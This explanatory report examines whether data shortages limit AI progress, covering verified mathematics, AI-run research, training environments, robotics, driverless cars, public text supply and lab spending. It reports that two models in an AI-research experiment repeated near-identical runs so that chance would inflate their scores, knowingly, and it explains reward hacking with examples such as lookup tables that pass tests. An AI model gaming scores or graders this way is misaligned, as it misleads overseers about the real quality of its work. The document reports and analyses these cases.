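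It is also unclear how much data OpenAI used to reach this ability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, complains in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the company disclosed nothing about the model's design, its training or any synthetic data. He says the system could be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean in a field where results can be checked. Human work may also have influenced the choice of problem or method. Before OpenAI announced its proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning which method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American.

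Lean has limits as a verifier too, because it can check only the statement that someone gives it in formal language. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof for one such space, but according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the company's manuscripts also make broader claims, including that infinitely many such spaces exist. Even with a proof, people may not yet understand why a theorem is true. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as raw research data that experts still have to turn into understanding.

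### Research with a noisy score

AI systems do much worse when each attempt takes a lot of computing and the score is unreliable. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model, giving each 3,000 hours of processor time. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that describes it.

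OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for training speed, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better, and their reasoning records show that they recognised this. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average. Lean, by contrast, would reject a wrong proof however many times it was submitted.

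The experiment also tested whether the models were held back by missing information. Newer models had apparently memorised the paper, and Fable 5 was given its text in a separate run, but none matched the original score, so knowing the idea was not enough to carry it out well. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies in which agents worked on the questions of unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering by themselves, but the papers' authors rejected the research.

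These comparisons cover one method and two papers, and they don't separate the effects of the cost of attempts, noise in the score, and a lack of training on research. The results still fit Karpathy's thesis, since the agents did best on the parts of the work that a program can check. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models did a year earlier.

### Tasks and graders as another kind of data

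Some people reply to Karpathy that checkable tasks are data too. Someone has to choose each task, build the setting in which the model works, and write the check. Practitioners call the setting an environment, a term that often includes the tasks and their graders. An environment for office work might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as making a table of revenue by region. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe much the same problems as people who collect text do.

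Forethought's three kinds of shortage apply here as well. More coding environments at the same difficulty add quantity, harder ones add quality, and environments for a new type of work add coverage. Labs began with mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and demand is now growing for environments that cover office tasks such as filing expense reports or updating customer records.

A bad grader teaches the wrong skill. In the taxi task, a function could pass all four tests by storing the four fares in a table:

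| Distance in the table | 1 km | 2 km | 8 km | 10 km | Any other distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare returned | 5 | 7 | 19 | 28 | 0 |

The reward would be 1, and training would make such answers more common. This is called reward hacking, and the interviewees name resistance to it as the main requirement for a good environment. They often describe cleverer cheats, such as a model repairing a program by searching the project's history for a later version in which a programmer had already fixed the fault. Hidden tests on random distances would stop the lookup table, but other cheats take many rounds of checking to find. Unit tests also give an elegant repair and a clumsy one the same reward if both pass.

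Task difficulty also needs care. If every attempt at a task fails, the task may be impossible, so some companies ask a second person to solve it without seeing the answer. Interviewees recommend a mixture of difficulties, including tasks the model can't solve yet, because success on easier tasks can help it solve those later. A lab might drop a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. Tasks should also share skills, so that practice on one helps with others.

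Barber and Denain think the main practical bottleneck is making many tasks without losing quality. One founder found it easy to hire experts but hard to manage them and check their work. A researcher at a newer lab worried that contractors use language models to write the tasks they are paid to invent. Another researcher said that many copies of websites are too buggy to use for training.

Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), arguing that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make training environments pointless, or they won't, which would mean general intelligence is not close. He reasons that people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use at work, so a model that learned as people do would not need an environment for each one. Progress could fall between these two cases, since environments may teach enough shared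 skills to reduce the practice each new program requires.

People still supply the specification when a model trains against a grader. The grader expresses what they want, as labels do, and the model cannot learn from it about work that no task covers. But a good grader can recognise an answer better than any its author could write, whereas a text shows only the answer its writer managed. One task can also support thousands of attempts. A lab can therefore still run short of environments, because people have to make them, but each one can supply much more training than a page of text.

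### Above the level of the best experts

Most improvements in training data so far have made it more like the best human work. Filters remove poor web pages, and companies pay experts for demonstrations or build environments out of software that experts wrote. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models that its systems can learn from. Forethought says these methods can improve data only up to a "human-quality ceiling", the best data that anyone could easily extract from experts and the things they have made.

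To go further, AI systems would have to make data better than any they have seen, which Forethought thinks they can do. A model that thinks for a long time may produce a better solution than it could give quickly, and training on such solutions teaches it to give them sooner. Constructing a hard problem and checking its answer is also often easier than solving it, so people can already build environments whose best solutions exceed human performance. AlphaGo Zero's search did something similar in Go, where the rules supplied a perfect check. Constructing data is still harder than collecting it, and Forethought expects progress to slow when models reach the ceiling.

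It also predicts a second slowdown, which it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models know the Transformer from millions of explanations, discussions and programs that people wrote. If an AI system invents a successor to the Transformer, the training data for the system's next version will contain almost nothing about the new design. A few papers by the inventor would not be enough, because current models need many varied examples to master an idea. The system could write many examples itself, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. Newer models had trouble with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization even after they had memorised the paper, which is consistent with this argument.

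Forethought does not expect either problem to stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months, and the lack of human data makes each take 50% longer. They would then take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, so progress would be slower but would still accelerate. The argument depends on the handicap staying about the same from one advance to the next. If each new level of quality were harder to construct than the last, the handicap would grow and the times might stop shrinking. Forethought would be surprised if the slowdowns more than doubled the total time. Training data in some fields is already close to the best that experts can produce, and if progress there has not slowed, Forethought thinks the effect of the ceiling is probably small.

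## Strong and weak fields, data supply and spending

Software has a huge amount of public data, tests that check a program in seconds, and many companies willing to pay for better coding models. Most fields where AI is weak lack all three, so we can't tell from their weakness alone which one matters. DePue blames missing data. The best tests of his claim are cases where the amount of data differs but the ease of checking results or the commercial effort is about the same.

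### Programming languages, human languages and cells

Federico Cassano and colleagues reported in 2024 that code models did well in popular languages but struggled with Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket, which have little public code. Automatic checking can't explain the difference, because unit tests work as well for OCaml as for Python. The researchers then had a model translate Python functions into the five languages, kept the translations that passed tests, and trained on them. The models improved because the tests had helped supply the examples they lacked.

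Models can write proofs in the language Lean even though little public Lean code exists. Its main public library, Mathlib, had about two million lines in 2025, compared with hundreds of billions of tokens in public collections of ordinary code. OpenAI's model still had a Lean version of its proof of the local smoothing conjecture within a day. A model can learn mathematics from ordinary textbooks and papers, so it may need existing Lean code mainly to learn the notation, and Lean can check any number of its attempts. OpenAI has not disclosed how much Lean code it generated for training.

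For human languages, researchers usually translate one exam many times. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported scores on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 26 other languages, including these:

| Language | Native speakers, roughly | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 85.5% |
| Welsh | under 1 million | 77.5% |
| Icelandic | under half a million | 76.5% |
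| Punjabi | over 100 million | 71.4% |
| Telugu | over 80 million | 62.0% |

The scores do not follow the number of speakers. Welsh public bodies must publish in both Welsh and English, which supplies exact translations, and Icelandic shares an alphabet and many word roots with English and German. Similarity to a language with plenty of text therefore probably matters, as well as the amount of text. Software translated the questions, so errors in the Telugu may account for part of the gap. But OpenAI later had professionals translate a similar test, and in late 2024 its o1 model still scored about 92 per cent in English and 75 per cent in Yoruba.

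Machine learning has had both a great success and a clear failure in biology. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most test proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurement. It had learned from about 170,000 known structures that biologists had been depositing in one public archive since 1971. No comparable archive records what happens inside a cell when someone changes its genes. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) tested seven deep networks, five of them large models that had already learned from measurements of millions of cells. The test data came from cells in which experimenters had boosted the activity of one of 100 genes or one of 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the data for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs.

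The rival method added the two separate effects. If boosting gene A raises the activity of some third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale, and boosting gene B raises it by 1, the method predicts a rise of 3 for both together. None of the seven models beat it. They had trained on millions of cells, but those cells were undisturbed, so the data did not cover the effects of changing genes. In line with this, a simple model gained more from pretraining on a different gene-changing experiment than from pretraining on the large collection of undisturbed cells. Slow checking is also part of the problem, because testing a prediction about a cell takes a laboratory experiment.

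Work that people seldom record is harder to test, because someone has to write it down first. For OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals then compared human and model results without knowing which was which. By December 2025, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the human in 71 per cent of comparisons. That is high for occupations that leave little trace on the web. But each task came with its files and a clear statement of what the client wanted, so the prompt supplied much of the knowledge that normally stays in someone's head. The data DePue describes as missing is mostly that kind of knowledge, which GDPval largely doesn't test.

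Commercial effort is the hardest cause to separate from data, because labs get data through effort. *A Stargate for Data* attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to dedicated research teams deliberately collecting text, tasks and environments. Both companies started from nearly the same internet, so public text cannot explain why their strengths differ. But DePue's explanation includes researchers' time as well as the data they gathered. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs concentrate on work that is valuable and easy to measure. Accounting may therefore lag behind software partly because labs turned to it later.

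### Language models that control robots

People often say that robotics is short of data. Nobody posted the grips and arm movements of daily life online, so robot makers have to record them. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the usual method, in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control and a model trains on the recordings. The roboticist in the article, who devised a set of hard tasks for humanoids, had expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but robots without one managed both after more video demonstrations.

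Such recordings are still scarce compared with text. Generalist AI, a robotics company, said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of them, a little over twice the number of hours a 20-year-old has been awake. Leading language models train on tens of thousands of times as much text as a person takes in while growing up. If the shortage were the main limit, models built for robots, which train on the recordings, should beat language models.

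In November 2026 language models held the top two places in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which ranks models that control robots across many benchmarks. The best model's odds of outscoring a given rival on the same test rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months, mostly because of general models that control the robot by writing code. Playground invites developers to have their models evaluated, so it gains from interest in such rankings.

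In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models little robot practice on each new task. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and light industrial tasks. It practised each task once in each of five new scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten more new scenes.

| Model | Episodes completed out of 100 |
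|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra completed every episode of the toy piano task, the abacus task and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model completed every episode of the walking task. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry got into the washing machine. The models did well when reasoning or planning solved most of the task, and badly when success depended on handling awkward or soft objects. Demonstrations teach this skill, but text mostly leaves it out.

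Results on physical robots are also improving quickly, even with soft objects. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the robot infrastructure company XDOF ran 16 tasks 30 times each on real two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra had averaged 19.6 per cent, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 per cent. It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. No model had unfolded the T-shirt in 143 earlier valid attempts.

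Playground suspects that OpenAI trained Astra on robot data, which would weaken this case against the data explanation. Across 21 language models, robot control skill mostly follows coding skill, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, about nine times the odds. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the robot rating rose by 317 points while the average coding percentile rose from 79 to 86. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved much more in coding over its predecessor, from 64 to 84, but gained only 70 robot points. Something beyond coding changed at OpenAI, though Playground admits that public results cannot identify it.

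Another explanation is that skills transferred from other training. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that people got the idea of trying GPT-6 Astra on robots after seeing the 3D models it had made of houses and car transmissions. An OpenAI employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm, and by the fifth attempt the model had produced a very good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. If skill with 3D shapes carries over to robot arms, other kinds of data could replace some of the missing robot data.

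Part of the job still needed training on movement itself. Anthropic found that earlier models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. Such controllers can often learn in simulation. For example, Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports a robot company's claim that its humanoid learned football from more than 140 years of simulated play against itself, after drills based on human movements.

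新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest between four general models from before GPT-6.2 Astra and policies built for robots. The general models were better at following instructions and judging space, but one of the dedicated policies beat all four in tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When the prompt told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The prompt supplied the one fact about pots that the model was missing, so it needed no retraining.

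### Closed ramps and 270 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has far more recorded experience than any maker of household robots. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes on those miles than comparable human drivers. An independent study, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

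Waymo's cars have nevertheless mishandled freeway closures for months. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports more than a dozen incidents since early April in California and Arizona of cars driving past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident one tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from operating cars on the state's freeways without a human at the wheel. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* notes that this followed corrective measures taken after similar incidents in May.

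Most of those miles probably gave the cars little data on freeway closures. Waymo had tested on freeways for years but began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, and closed ramps are unusual even on freeways. If a car met one every 200,000 miles, 270 million miles would contain 1,350 encounters, and cars that handled 99 per cent of them correctly would still make about 13 mistakes. That many mistakes would barely change an average over all miles, so a very good crash record can hide a serious weakness at construction sites. The record also combines many versions of the software, as the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer pointed out to Sataua.

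Missing examples are only part of the explanation. Carmakers have to file defect reports with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, which publishes them. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the car may fail to recognise the construction zone, or may wrongly give priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. More pictures of traffic cones would help with the first fault, but not necessarily with the second. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar defect on faster roads, where a car may detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop.

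Karpathy's 2017 recipe for fixing a rare failure was to add labelled examples of it and train again. By November Waymo had recordings of more than a dozen failures and had been able to act on them for about half a year, but its cars still entered closures. This is weak evidence against the recipe, because nobody outside the company knows whether it retrained the cars on such examples or changed something else. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars that month for entering closures and, separately, for not staying stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. A new human driver knows what to do in both situations after reading a sign or being told once.

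### How much public text there is

DePue estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text, without saying how he arrived at the number. It matches the central estimate of Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, whose range runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their method has several steps:

1. Find how common certain words are in a sample of web pages, then look up how many pages a search engine reports for each word. If a word appears on 1 per cent of the sampled pages and the search engine reports 2.5 billion pages, it has indexed about 250 billion. That is roughly their figure for Google.
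2. Multiply the number of pages by the plain text on an average one, about 7,000 bytes, and divide by 4 bytes per token. This gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their own central figure, which allows for uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion.
3. Remove the share that is too poor to train on, and count several passes over the rest as extra text.

Because of step 3, the 300 trillion includes repetition, so the amount of distinct useful text must be smaller. If DePue's figure comes from this estimate, he has overstated how much such text there is. The result also depends heavily on how strict the quality filter is. At the filtering rates Mohri and colleagues measured, the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl would shrink to about 31 trillion after the RefinedWeb rules and 5 trillion after DCLM-Baseline's classifier.

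An earlier version of the same paper, from 2022, forecast that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. A shortage has not stopped the labs, for two main reasons. The 2022 version counted mostly books, news, scientific papers and similar text as high-quality, but filtered web pages turned out to train models about as well. Muennighoff and colleagues also showed that a model can usefully go through the same text several times. The 2024 version moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the most likely year. A simple calculation gives about the same answer. If training sets doubled every year from the 15 trillion tokens of a large model in 2024, they would reach 300 trillion in a little over four years.

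These dates depend on demand as much as on supply. Labs have shifted effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the text will last longer if pretraining sets grow more slowly. New text will not help much. A stock of 300 trillion tokens growing at 3 per cent a year, the rate Kim and colleagues cite, gains about 9 trillion tokens a year, less than one large training run uses. The forecast also leaves out private text, which DePue thinks holds most of the useful data.

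### Crawlers, courts and company archives

Public text is no longer always available to AI companies. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to state which automated programs (crawlers) may copy their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) tracked 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. In about a year, owners had fully closed off 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and 28 per cent of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sites. Many more sites, covering 45 per cent of C4, restricted the use of their text in their terms of service. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

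These restrictions may narrow training data less than one might expect from the percentages. A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore, and it does not delete the copies that companies and archives already hold. To measure the effect of obeying these requests, Dongyang Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without the pages whose owners had opted out by January 2025. They found practically no loss of general knowledge, but the models did get worse in specialised subjects such as biomedical research when the training text left out major publishers. Blocking therefore affects coverage more than quantity, as one would expect if general facts appear on thousands of sites and specialist facts on a few.

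In the United States, courts decide whether copying a copyrighted work for training counts as "fair use", which needs no permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned, but that fair use did not cover downloading and keeping pirated copies. The company settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that such training would often be illegal if authors proved that the output harmed the market for their books.

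Such rulings do more to put a price on text than to forbid its use. At about 100,000 tokens a book, the half-million books in the settlement contain some 50 billion tokens, about 0.3% of a 15-trillion-token training set. At the settlement's rate, the whole set would cost $450 billion, which no lab could afford. Buying and scanning second-hand books costs a tiny fraction as much, and DePue cites Anthropic's scanning project as an example of how labs will acquire data.

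Company archives may be harder to buy. DePue suggests persuading important companies to stop deleting old records, even before anyone has agreed to buy them, and running some businesses at a loss to get their data. A reader commenting on *A Stargate for Data* raises the same obstacle as Forethought, that a firm gives away its advantage by sharing its data. The commenter predicts that most large firms will insist that AI providers retain none of it, and expects this to push labs towards models that learn on the job inside each customer's own systems.

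### What labs pay

Most figures on spending come from companies that sell data or people close to them. Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews. The price of a simple website copy comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and the cost of compute comes from Mechanize, which sells environments.

| What a lab buys | Reported cost | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| One training task | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees |
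| One very complex software task | $20,000, rarely | Interviewees |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| A faithful copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Exclusive rights to environments or tasks | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price | Two founders |
| Compute to train on one task | About $2,400 | Mechanize |

The last row suggests that labs should buy better tasks, since a bad one wastes $2,400 of compute. Mechanize benefits from this conclusion, but the reasoning holds if the figure is even roughly right. Replacing a $200 task with a $2,000 one raises the total cost, including compute, only from $2,600 to $4,400. A lab gains if the model learns more than about 1.7 times as much from the better task.

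Totals are even less certain. DePue puts spending on outside data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, again without a derivation, and expects more than $100 billion by 2030, which would require spending to nearly double every year. He also passes on a rumour that Mercor, which recruits experts to write and grade training data, has revenue of $2 billion and a few million people under contract. Even if all of that revenue went to the experts, three million people would earn about $670 each on average, so most would be doing very little work. Demand seems to be growing. Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reports that the company intends to open an office in Asia next year and sell to Chinese developers.

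Labs spend far more on compute than on data. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the year before. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic has since spent nearly $10 billion on compute in one quarter, more than DePue's estimate of what all labs pay data vendors in a year. Some of that compute is presumably used to answer customers' questions instead of training models, so the comparison overstates the gap.

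### Budget shares and shortages

These totals don't show that compute is the limiting input. A lab's spending on an input is its price times the quantity bought, and both can be low for reasons unrelated to how much the input matters. Text from the web cost early labs almost nothing, but they could not have built language models without it. Labs also spend nothing on recordings that don't exist, such as a log of how a factory's best mechanic finds a fault.

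A shortage of data can even reduce data's share of spending. Suppose a lab has $34 million, and each task costs $1,000 to buy and $2,400 of compute to train on. The lab can afford 10,000 tasks, and data takes 29 per cent of the budget. Now suppose vendors can supply only 5,000 good tasks. The lab pays $5 million for them and spends $12 million on compute to train on them. If it spends the remaining $17 million on more compute, perhaps to repeat the same tasks, data's share of the budget falls by half, to 15 per cent, because the lab could not buy more good tasks.

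Rising prices are also ambiguous evidence of a shortage. If vendors charged $3,000 for each of those 5,000 tasks, data's share would jump to 44 per cent, which could reflect a real shortage. But even when data is easy to buy, labs may pay more per task because their models have outgrown easy ones, because they want exclusive rights, or because investors have given them more money to spend. Chips can get more expensive too, so a rise in data prices is weak evidence of a shortage unless it is faster than the rise in compute prices.

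Whether tasks or compute limits a model more depends on how much the model would improve with another million dollars of each. A lab that spends well buys whichever would help more until additional spending on either would help equally. At that point neither is the single limit, whatever their shares of the budget. Labs can run this comparison on their own models, but they don't publish the results.
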